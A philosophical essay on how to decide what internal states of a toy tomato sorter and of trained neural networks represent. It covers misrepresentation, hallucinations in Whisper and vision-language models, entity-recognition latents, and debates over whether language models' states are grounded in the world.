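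Some contents are still better than others. Activity in the rodent hippocampus correlates with both where the animal is and where it is about to turn. Researchers found that it correlates with the intended turn only because the animals drift to one side as they prepare for it. Richmond thinks this is enough to justify the location-based model.

An engineer who wants to predict which tomatoes will activate *h* should use "red", which has only 10 exceptions. A manager who wants to know why the sorter makes money may prefer "ripe". On Richmond's view, they aren't disagreeing about a hidden property of the unit. Frances Egan holds a related view, which Richmond calls deflationism. On her account, the real scientific theory describes in mathematical terms what a system computes, and content is a "gloss" that connects that description to the ability we wanted to explain.

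Realists think this leaves out something important. Cummins compared the use of content in psychology to a loan, and thought the science would have poor foundations if nobody could explain what representation is in a way that fits it. William Ramsey and Sprevak argue that representations have causes and effects. Richmond replies that this shows only that certain states exist, not that they share a special property of representing. Trees also have effects, such as stubbed toes, even if biologists can't say what all trees have in common.

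I think Richmond's reply succeeds against that argument, since switching off *h* changes the output whatever we call *h*. But a realist can raise a different objection: if a frog swallows a pellet and starves, it seems to have got something wrong, whether or not any scientist is modelling it. Richmond could say that the frog failed to feed itself. But he can't offer a fact that makes the frog's visual state false apart from anyone's purposes, which is what Millikan and Neander were trying to explain. The loss is smaller for the sorter, because people's purposes already help set the standard for its outputs.

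### Separating the candidates in a network

Researchers often find units that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and call them *polysemantic*. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue on interpreting neural networks, points out that some of these units might have a single meaning and sometimes respond in error. A pattern that responds to horses, and sometimes to cows at night, could mean "horse or cow at night", or it could mean "horse" and respond to the cows by mistake. The dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised the pattern to do, though one participant doubts that this is ultimately the right solution.

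A more complete procedure would be:

1. List the candidates, including ones nearer to the input and combinations such as "ripe or red".
2. Find or make inputs on which they disagree, changing one property at a time where possible.
3. Record when the state occurs, and what the rest of the system then does.
4. Look at which responses the system corrects when it gets more evidence.
5. Check whether the training set contained any cases that separate the candidates.
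6. Report which candidates remain, and which theory of content would choose between them.

In the Othello network, the second step was enough to separate "black" from "belongs to the player about to move", because the two agree only on every other turn. In the sorter, three kinds of input do the same work, including the pale green tomato under the red lamp:

| Input | If *h* means "ripe" | "Ripe or red" | "Red" | "Reddish pixels" | Result |
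|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, green-skinned | On | On | Off | Off | Off for all 50 |
| Unripe, red | Off | On | On | On | On for all 40 |
| Unripe, pale green, red lamp | Off | Off | Off | On | On |

"Reddish pixels" correctly predicts every row, but some content about pixels always will, because the network receives only pixels. A lamp can make a unit that means "red" respond in error, so one failed prediction doesn't refute "red". To choose between the two, we need evidence about which responses are errors, which is why we look at corrections.

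Suppose the sorter could take a second picture under white light and change its answer. If it withdrew "ripe" for the pale green tomato, that would be evidence against "reddish pixels" as the content. If it also had a firmness sensor and withdrew "ripe" for hard red tomatoes, the final output would track ripeness, though *h* might still represent only redness. Rats provide this kind of evidence when they update their maps after going the wrong way. The actual sorter can't correct itself, and retraining it wouldn't be a good substitute, because it would learn to track whichever property we used to label the new pictures, whether ripeness or redness.

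Networks that make predictions allow another test. In a comment under the forum dialogue, a reader proposes judging a "horse" response by what the observer expects to see when someone shines a torch on the animal. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow" is a fair description of the state. If they confidently expect a horse, they were wrong about the cow. Researchers could try this by giving a dark picture of a cow to a network that restores noisy pictures and seeing what it draws. The test is limited because it assumes that we already know the content of the prediction.

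A system's training history often can't settle which content is correct when these tests leave the question open. If the sorter's engineers had labelled for redness instead, each training picture would have received the same label, and with the same starting weights and order of examples, every change to the weights would have been identical. Those changes therefore give no reason to choose "ripe" over "red". A historical theory could include the engineers' reasons for choosing the labels, but then their intentions would determine the content, as the teacher's did in Fodor's example.

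An engineer can report that *h* responds to pictures that look red and that the sorter uses it to output "ripe". The tests count against "ripe or red", since none of the 50 ripe green-skinned tomatoes set off *h* and that reading predicts that all of them would. None of these theories supports that reading either. The tests don't settle whether *h* means "red" or "ripe". If content is what the unit came to respond to, on the narrower sense of "ripe", *h* means "red" and makes 10 errors. If content is what made the output successful, *h* means "ripe" and makes 100. Testing more tomatoes would make the error count under each reading more precise, but it wouldn't settle which reading to use.

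## Faulty outputs of trained networks: noise, silence and missing images

In the imaginary test of the tomato sorter, noise behind a lens cap made it output "ripe" with no tomato in view. Researchers have run similar tests on real networks that label pictures, transcribe speech, describe images and answer questions. All of these networks received some input, such as a silent recording or the text of a question about a missing X-ray. So an output can be "of nothing" only in the sense that the kind of object it is supposed to be of, such as a speaker or an X-ray, is absent.

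### Classifiers and noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that people can't recognise but that an image classifier labels with confidence. They mainly studied AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program started with random pictures, changed them at random, and kept any picture that beat the previous best score for some category. In one version every pixel varied separately, so the pictures looked like television static. In the other, a formula generated regular patterns.

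After 20,000 rounds, the static reached a median confidence of only about 22% across the categories, although 45 categories had a picture that scored at least 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. A smaller network for handwritten digits was easier to fool, and within 50 rounds the program found static that scored 99.99% for every digit. The program had to search for these pictures, and it mostly failed with static on AlexNet, so the experiment doesn't show that classifiers confidently label any static they get.

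The high scores are less strange than they look. A classifier like AlexNet turns its raw scores *s* into probabilities with the formula

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>,

so only the differences between scores matter. With three categories, scores of 12, 7 and 7 give the first category 98.7%, and so do scores of 2, −3 and −3. High confidence therefore means that a category beat its rivals, not that the picture resembles the training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the network assigns each label to a much larger region of possible pictures than the training photographs occupy. They thought that a network which also estimated how probable the picture itself was could discount its own answer, but the models of the time could not do this for pictures of that size.

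Suppose AlexNet labels one of these patterns "baseball". Unlike the jammed unit's output, this label depended on the picture, since the program worked by changing pixels and checking the score. The label seems best read as false of the picture. The engineers trained and tested AlexNet on picture files, so the natural reading of its output is "this picture shows a baseball", which makes the picture the source object. If such labels are instead supposed to be of physical objects, this one is of nothing, because no camera photographed anything. The network's internal states may need a different verdict. The "baseball" picture had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. If the states behind the label represent only such features, they were right and only the label was wrong.

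AlexNet also had no way to output "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling pictures and retrained the network, and its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88% to 12%. The same remedy did nothing for the digit network, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The new category also let AlexNet make a mistake it could not have made before, which was to report wrongly that there was nothing to recognise. When the retrained network was shown 70 pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula until they looked like real things, it put 45 of them in the new category. It had apparently learned to detect the look of formula-made pictures rather than the absence of a recognisable object.

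The most relevant change since 2014 is that some networks now output sentences, which can state that a picture is only static or that no picture has arrived.

### Speech recognisers and silence

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on 13,140 short clips from interviews, some of them with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. They ran the clips in April and May 2023, looked for transcripts that changed between runs and contained too many words, and checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 clips. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the others, and was more likely to do so when a clip had longer stretches without speech. The method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, so these rates are probably too low.

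One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". On the first run, Whisper wrote about taking the bread and adding butter, then added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl. On the second run, it added something about egg wash instead. The opening is a garbled version of what the speaker said, and the rest is invented but continues the talk of food. Both transcripts attribute to a real speaker a sentence they never said, which is false content about a source object.

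Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) later tested four other recognisers on noise, and they produced text for between 25% and 36% of the files.

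Other researchers have tested Whisper on recordings without speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected over 300,000 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and complete silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, a company preprint by Zolkepli (2026), included 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) checked how often text got past Whisper's own filter for passages without speech. The failure rates differ widely, partly because each study counted different things.

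| Study | Recordings | Counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 clips of speech with pauses | Invented phrases or sentences | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files without speech | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips, mostly without speech | Getting past the filter | 86.9% |

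Whisper fails on 62% of the room-tone clips, or on 100% if a lone full stop counts as a failure. A full stop doesn't ascribe anything to anyone, so it is the clearest case here of an output with no content.

By contrast, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", which made up about 35% of the invented outputs that Barański and colleagues collected, do have content. In a transcript, they mean that somebody spoke those words. If a transcript is supposed to be of a speaker, these lines are of nothing, but they are better described as false. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) states the usual rule that the correct transcript of audio without speech is empty. Under this rule, a transcript reports on the whole recording and an empty one means that nobody spoke, so "thanks for watching" is false of the recording. The sorter's labels, unlike this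 rule, left open what the right output is when there is nothing to report, as with an empty belt.

It is less clear that the invented words derive from the sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of their recordings to set lengths. Whisper wrote text for 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second ones, but less than a third of the time was it the same text it had written for the original file. Stock phrases therefore seem closer to the output of a jammed unit than to a garbled report. Recordings of animals, however, often produced words like "woof". This text does derive from the source, but the source is of the wrong kind, like the rubber ball that the sorter classified as ripe. The transcript is false if it means that a person said "woof", but it describes the sound quite well.

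Training may even have rewarded Whisper for producing the stock phrases. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying text. Aparin and colleagues point out that nobody checked this text by hand, so silence or music may have come with captions unrelated to the sound. If many videos ended with music and the caption "thanks for watching", then producing that phrase in response to music is correct by the training labels, but people who use Whisper to find out what was said will still call it an error.

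### A signal for "no speech"

Whisper, unlike AlexNet, has a state that is supposed to indicate that there is nothing to transcribe, namely its calculated probability that the audio contains no speech. The standard software discards a passage if this probability is above 0.6 and Whisper's confidence in its text is also low. When noise gets past this filter because the no-speech probability is low, Whisper has misrepresented whether there is anything to transcribe, as well as the words. Zolkepli notes that some software that companies use to run Whisper has no setting for this threshold. The network's weights are the same in that software, but nothing acts on the no-speech probability, much as nothing acts on the sorter's unit *g*.

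Aparin and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound before a decoder writes the text. The probes could partly predict which clips without speech would get past the filter. On average, they ranked a clip that got past above one that didn't about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to shift a few latents in two of the encoder's layers, which cut the failure rate from 87% to 27%. So the fault already shows up before the decoder writes anything. The decoder matters too. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut failures by over 80%, and Aparin and colleagues say it did so by retraining a few of the decoder's components.

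The shift also raised Whisper's error rate on clear English speech from 2.1% to 3.7%, and on one set of Chinese recordings from about 11% to 66%. Aparin and colleagues attribute the Chinese result partly to an autoencoder that had probably not been trained on Chinese speech. Whatever the cause, the intervention changed much more than a mistaken "speech" signal, so it doesn't isolate a state with the content "nobody is speaking".

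Zolkepli reports a similar problem with retraining. One version of Whisper, whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data, wrote words for only 17% of the room-tone clips. But it also recovered only 41% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 70% for the original, because it had learned to write less rather than to detect silence. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic voices speaking the same stock phrases, so that the network could do well only by distinguishing clips with speech from clips without it. The best resulting version wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. This result is much better evidence of an internal state that tracks the absence of speech, although this version still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

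Developers can also leave Whisper unchanged and run a separate voice detector on the audio first. In tests by Barański and colleagues on speech mixed with other sounds, a good detector reduced the rate of detected invented text from about 21% to 0.2%. The combined system has a working signal for "no speech" even if Whisper does not.

### Images that nobody supplied

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but attached no images. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90–100%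 of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, and it named diseases more often than it gave a normal result.

Suppose a model receives no X-ray but answers that the X-ray shows a broken rib. The answer ascribes a property to an X-ray that the model never received, so this part of its content is about nothing. The same answer also has false content about the conversation, because it implies that the user supplied an X-ray.

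The case is harder to judge when an image exists but the researchers have withheld it. On six standard tests, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. A small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test beat radiologists by more than 10% on questions it had not seen. Test questions and answers may have leaked into the training data of the larger models, but the questions themselves can also carry information about the images. Whoever wrote "What type of fracture is visible" had presumably seen the X-ray, and the wording reveals that something was broken. The model's answer can then be about that X-ray, just as a belief based on testimony is about what the witness saw. Any visual details that the model adds do not come from the X-ray, even if they happen to fit it.

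Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, and its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present, but acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. An instruction to guess could also change the answers in other ways. It is still odd that telling the model about the missing image made so much difference when the absence itself often made so little. The absence does change the input, because an image normally adds a large block of data. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that researchers can recover from a model's activations whether it is describing a missing image. The information therefore seems to be present in the activations, but that is not evidence that the model uses it to decide whether to answer.

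*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to training in which every question comes with its image, so the loss never defines a correct answer for a missing image. The researchers compared the right image, a blank image, and a real image of the same kind that did not belong to the question. After they trained a model to tell right images from wrong ones and to decline, it no longer invented descriptions of blank images, but it still did so for some wrong images from the same field. It also sometimes made the opposite mistake, refusing to answer about a suitable image and so wrongly signalling that there was none.

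The researchers scored each answer against a caption of the image the model had actually received, in effect treating that image as the source object. If a model receives patient B's X-ray with a question about patient A, and describes a fracture that only A has, the description is false of its source, even though it is true of the X-ray the user had in mind.

### Made-up names

Language models also supply details about people, films and academic papers that don't exist. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal states that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find latents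 that were active almost only for one group or the other. In the smallest Gemma model, one latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues next changed these states in the chat-tuned version of the model. When they raised the "unknown" latent, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they blocked that signal, it refused far less often. Raising the "unknown" latent also made the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Raising the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Larger models showed the same pattern more weakly.

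Some of the refusals count as what Harding calls corrections. The model had been about to invent an answer about an unknown name, and it stopped once its activations were changed to indicate that the name was unknown. This is evidence that the state was wrong before the change. However, the change was about twice as large as the model's normal activations at that point, so it may have had abnormal effects. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues made changes of the same strength along ten random latents.

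Two findings count against the reading that the latent means "refuse" and has nothing to do with names. The autoencoders were trained on the model before the chat training in which developers teach such refusals. Raising the latent also made later parts of the model use the name less when retrieving facts, a step that comes before any refusal. The tests do less to distinguish "I can't recall facts about this" from "this name is rare in the training text", because the names a model fails on are mostly rare. Testing a name that occurs often in that text but with no facts attached would help.

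When the model answered about Wilson Brown, the input text contained a name that belonged to no player. Evans and McDowell hold that some thoughts can't exist without their object, and on their view the sentence "Wilson Brown was born in 1994" would fail to express such a thought. If the sentence instead means that there is a player of that name who was born in 1994, it is false. This second reading is more natural for an invented academic reference, because citing a paper implies that it exists. "Michael Joordan" is probably a misspelling, so an answer about Michael Jordan's career could be about him even though the input was garbled.

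A model with these signals can treat an invented name as familiar or a famous one as unknown, and the sorter can't make either mistake. The model's answers about its own knowledge can also be wrong. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the models whether they were sure they knew a particular name, the answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Raising the latents shifted these answers only a little, so a mistaken "yes" doesn't establish that the internal signal was mistaken too.

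### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

Most of these researchers call the faults "hallucinations", but they define the term differently. Koenecke and colleagues apply it to any undesirable text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the input, which could include a garbled report. Aparin and colleagues use it more narrowly, for output that is fluent and has no connection to the input. Asadi and colleagues instead reserve it for an invented detail within a genuine task, such as a made-up citation in an essay, and call the description of a missing image a "mirage".

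In people, a hallucination is an experience of something that isn't there. The word therefore suggests a perceptual state with content but no source object, which is why Barański and colleagues think it suits speech and image recognition. For most falsehoods from language models they prefer "confabulation", which in people means filling a gap in memory with invented details without intending to deceive. This term implies false content and places the fault in recall rather than perception. It fits the case of Wilson Brown well, because the signals that Ferrando and colleagues found affect how the model retrieves facts. It fits the missing X-ray less well, since there is nothing for the model to recall.

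Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the term "hallucination" in favor of "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Frankfurt's bullshitter misleads people about what he is up to, though he need not say anything false (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model can't be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that merely looks as if it were true or false. They distinguish two kinds of bullshitter and hold that language models are clearly at least one of them.

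This label is a criticism of how a sentence was produced, like the complaint about a jammed unit that happens to output "ripe" for a ripe tomato. It doesn't imply that the outputs lack content, since a sentence with no content couldn't be true by accident. But the label applies equally to a model's correct answers about Michael Jordan and its invented ones about Wilson Brown, so it doesn't help anyone find the fault in the invented ones.

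The experiments on names limit what "indifferent to truth" can mean, because whether the model answers depends partly on a state that tracks whether it can answer correctly. Hicks and colleagues could fairly reply that a fuel gauge also tracks the petrol without caring about it. But then their claim is that the model lacks concern for the truth, not that what it writes has no connection to what is true.

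Critics have also objected to the word "bullshit". *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and that a language model isn't one. If so, the model can't be trying to mislead anyone about what it is doing, although Hicks and colleagues could still use a weaker sense of the word that requires only indifference to truth. Routledge, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education and undermines efforts to reduce harm there. That may give teachers a good reason to avoid the word, but it doesn't affect whether a model's answer about Wilson Brown is false or about nobody.

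## Deciding what a language model's states represent

When a language model answers a question about the invented player Wilson Brown, there is no person for the answer to be about. Paris does exist, but that alone doesn't mean that anything inside the model represents it. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activation that is strong whenever a text concerns Paris. When they strengthen it during a passage about Rome, the model starts writing about the Seine and the Louvre, so the model evidently uses the pattern. This "Paris state", which is an invented example, could represent any of four things:

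- the word "Paris"
- the way "Paris" and other words occur together in text
- what people believe about Paris
- the city itself

A sceptic might add that the state represents nothing. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that these models work partly by processing representations of the kind that brains use, rather than entirely by memorising text and looking up likely continuations. His argument does not settle which candidate is right.

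What a language model's sentences mean is a separate question from what its internal states represent. A photocopier can reproduce a guidebook's true sentences about Paris, although nothing in the photocopier represents the city.

### Why text always fits

The word "Paris" is the easiest candidate to test. "Paris carried Helen off to Troy" contains the word but is about a Trojan prince, while "the French capital" refers to the city without using the word. If the Paris state is weak for the first and strong for the second, it doesn't represent the word. A passage about the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas tests a crude version of the second candidate, because it contains many words that usually accompany "Paris" but is about somewhere else.

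No such test can rule out every pattern in text, just as no test of the sorter could rule out every content about pixels. If the city *W* affects the activation *A* only through text *T*, counting the training text, the prompt and any ratings people gave, then

*I*(*W*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *A*).

The activation can't carry more information about the city than about the text. If a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on, the activation can therefore never represent the city rather than the text. That would require a theory in which a state can represent a distant cause, such as Millikan's, in which the frog's state has the content "food".

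### The vector grounding argument

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026; first circulated in 2023) applies theories of this kind to language models. Its title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but they seem to have the same problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. The octopus knows nothing about coconuts, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the castaway who reads it.

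Coelho Mollo and Millière think the story is misleading. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and the system uses the information.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or learning, gave the state the function of carrying that information.

They add that a state can meet both conditions in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

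A model can meet the first condition fairly easily. People who had been to Paris wrote about it, others repeated what they read, and the model's weights depend on the resulting text. This connects the model to Paris through other people, but humans are often connected to things in the same way. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have told them, and they can still think about it.

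The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it can do this well or badly whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences adds a function that does concern the world. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. A method called *direct preference optimisation* then makes the chosen answers more probable. For a chosen answer *y*<sub>+</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>−</sub>, the standard form of the loss is

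*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*<sub>+</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub>)) − log(*p*(*y*<sub>−</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub>))]).

Here *p* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour.

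Suppose the judges prefer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon". If the Paris state makes the first answer more probable, the procedure preserves or strengthens the state's influence. On this account, it does so because the state carries information about the city, so carrying that information becomes the state's function. The model can still get facts about Paris wrong, and such errors count as misrepresentations.

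Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states are about things, when models already write impressively without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate, since some simple animals have states with content and a complex machine could do remarkable things without any.

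The reply is reasonable, but it commits them to a strange result, which they accept. Two language models, like the trained sorter and the accidental one, could have the same weights but different histories. One might reach those weights through pre-training and fine-tuning, and the other, by an extraordinary coincidence, through pre-training alone. Any state that owed its content to fine-tuning in the first model would then lack that content in the second.

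### What pre-training might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a fact than there are facts. If a model has to predict sentences about the locations of 200 cities, and each location can be stated in 1,000 ways, memorising every sentence would take 200,000 entries, while storing the 200 locations and 1,000 sentence patterns separately would take only 1,200. Since predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, training should favour states that track the facts the sentences describe.

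Their best example is the Othello network. Its activations encode the board, and its predictions change when researchers edit that encoding. They concede that games, with their fixed pieces and exact rules, are a special case, and that the argument probably holds only in limited domains.

Another difference may be more important: texts about Paris can be wrong about the city, whereas a list of legal Othello moves completely determines the board position. If every author had placed Paris on the coast, a model that located it inland would have predicted their sentences worse, and training would have changed it to match them. So pre-training selects for tracking the city only as far as the text is accurate, which makes it hard to say whether the state's function is to track the city or what people write about it.

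They also suggest that in-context learning can give a model a task that concerns the world. For instance, researchers have given models a few examples that pair colour words with amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the amounts that match a new word such as "cyan". Success depends on what colour cyan is. The suggestion relies on the assumption that the model performs a kind of selection among its own activations as it reads the prompt.

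### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model can represent Paris without seeing pictures of the city or moving through its streets, since fine-tuning on text can be enough. They also hold that neither seeing pictures nor moving through the streets is sufficient.

CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. This training connects vectors for words to vectors for images, but success at matching doesn't clearly depend on anything beyond the pictures and captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that CLIP's states represent things in the world. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions for a robot. Nobody retrained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so controlling the robot added nothing to what the model's states represent. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained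 the whole model to turn pictures and instructions into successful movements. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems of this kind, including Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training selects some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way.

The verdict on SayCan follows from their conditions, but they seem too strict about CLIP. If tracking the facts behind sentences is an efficient way to predict text, tracking the objects in pictures should also be an efficient way to match pictures with captions. Photographs have an advantage over text, since a camera usually records what was in front of it, while an author can be mistaken. Either the argument from pre-training supports attributing some representations of the world to CLIP, or it supports attributing fewer to text-only models than they suggest.

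### The city or people's beliefs about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the same kind of theory but argues that current models have trouble meeting the condition about selection. On its account, activations represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

The formula for preference optimisation supports this objection because it includes which answer the judges chose but not whether that answer was true. Marseille is older than Paris, but if the judges thought Paris was the oldest city in France, they would choose that answer, and the weights would change exactly as they would if it were true.

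Suppose the judges assess 100 statements about Paris, 60 of them true. They accept 55 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones, and the trained model has a state that is active for exactly the 60 they accepted. The state makes 10 errors if it represents which statements are true, and none if it represents which statements people believe. As with *h*, the lack of errors isn't a reason to prefer the second reading.

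The phrase "represents human beliefs" could also mean two things. The state could be about people and have the content that people believe Paris is old. Or it could have the same content as their belief, that Paris is old, and so be about the city. When a teacher marks answers by her own beliefs, we don't conclude that everything her pupil learns is about her. If fine-tuning only passes on the content of people's beliefs, it supports the fourth candidate, not the third.

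Neander's condition for contents that are too near also gives some support for taking the city as the content. The judges' beliefs about the Eiffel Tower mostly depend on where it is, so responding to those beliefs can be a means of responding to the tower. The support is weaker where the judges' beliefs don't depend on the facts, as with a legend that everyone repeats and nobody has checked. So the right answer may vary by topic. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise limit their claim to topics on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

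*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people could freely alter the training text and ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model's states stay connected to the world. That is true, but requiring a guarantee asks too much, as Dretske did when he required certainty. A corrupted training set would give us reason to distrust the Paris state without showing that it was never about Paris.

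### Selection by words

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a reply to a 2025 version of the vector grounding argument, Cojocariu objects to applying these theories to language models at all. Philosophers developed them for animals like frogs, and a frog starves if its own fly detector fails. He argues that training a language model instead selects for adequate language, and that the model gets its connection to the world from the human raters, who have their own.

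He grants that a causal chain runs from fires to sentences about fire to the model's weights. But a fly controls the frog's detector from moment to moment, whereas no fire controls the model's state that way. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside", "heavy" and "storm" differently, because going outside can kill them and the storms are made of dust. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers write.

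The Mars story shows that the model doesn't keep up with changes in the world, but not that its states lack content. An old atlas still shows a border that has since moved, and we call it out of date because it is about that border. People's beliefs about distant places also stay the same until they hear of a change. Likewise, the model's advice about fresh air is a reason to say that it misrepresents the settlers' surroundings, which it could do only if its states had content.

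Cojocariu also compares language models to pictures. He writes that a photograph preserves the layout of a scene, but nobody would say that it refers to the cat in it. In his view, a language model has even less claim to refer, like a generated picture of a cat that never existed. But on Evans's account, a photograph can be of a particular cat, and inaccurate about it, without referring to the cat as a speaker does. The Paris state could likewise carry content about the city without the model referring to anything.

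His point about borrowed standards is stronger because it identifies a real difference between frogs and language models, but it is hard to explain why that difference would prevent a model's states from having content. The tomato sorter also got its standard from people, who would have suffered the consequences of its mistakes. If borrowing a standard prevents a state from having content, *h* has none either, even though light from a tomato controls it as directly as a fly controls the frog's detector. If direct control is what matters, the objection no longer depends on who provides the standard, and it would also count against the content of any belief that people have acquired purely from testimony, including the beliefs about uranium. Cojocariu would answer that people first connect with the world through experience, and that language builds on this connection. That may be right about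 how people come to understand words, but Coelho Mollo and Millière were not claiming that models understand anything.

A reader commenting on their post raises the opposite worry, that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to make it work properly, so on the vector grounding account it might well have simple representations. Anyone who finds that absurd will want an extra condition, such as the map-like structure that Ramsey requires.

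### A map of cities

A model has states for many cities, and the relations among those states may match the relations among the cities. Such a match could help determine what the states represent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that the match is enough only if the model exploits it and this explains the model's success at a task.

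An invented example shows what researchers would have to find. The kilometres below are real, but the other two columns are made up.

| Pair of cities | Kilometres apart | Texts that mention both | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Lyon | 390 | 500 | 3.9 |
| Lyon and Marseille | 280 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Paris and Marseille | 660 | 400 | 6.6 |

The activations match the geography. If they reflected only how often two names appear together, Paris and Lyon would be the closest pair, and Lyon and Marseille would be the furthest apart. The result is therefore evidence against a crude version of the co-occurrence candidate, but not against every version, because texts also contain phrases like "two hours south of Lyon", from which a model could infer the distances.

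To show that the model exploits the match, researchers would have to intervene:

1. Ask the model whether Lyon or Nice is nearer to Marseille. The right answer is Nice, about 160 kilometres away.
2. Move Lyon's activation until its distance from Marseille's corresponds to 100 kilometres, and ask again. A model that uses the spacing should now answer "Lyon".
3. As a control, move Lyon's activation just as far in a direction that leaves its distance from Marseille unchanged. The answer should stay "Nice".

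Even then, what the map represents depends on the task. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a map that only helps a model produce probable text may not represent France. Fine-tuning on human ratings selects against answers because their meaning is inappropriate, for instance because they are false. A map that helps the model avoid such answers is a better candidate for a map of France.

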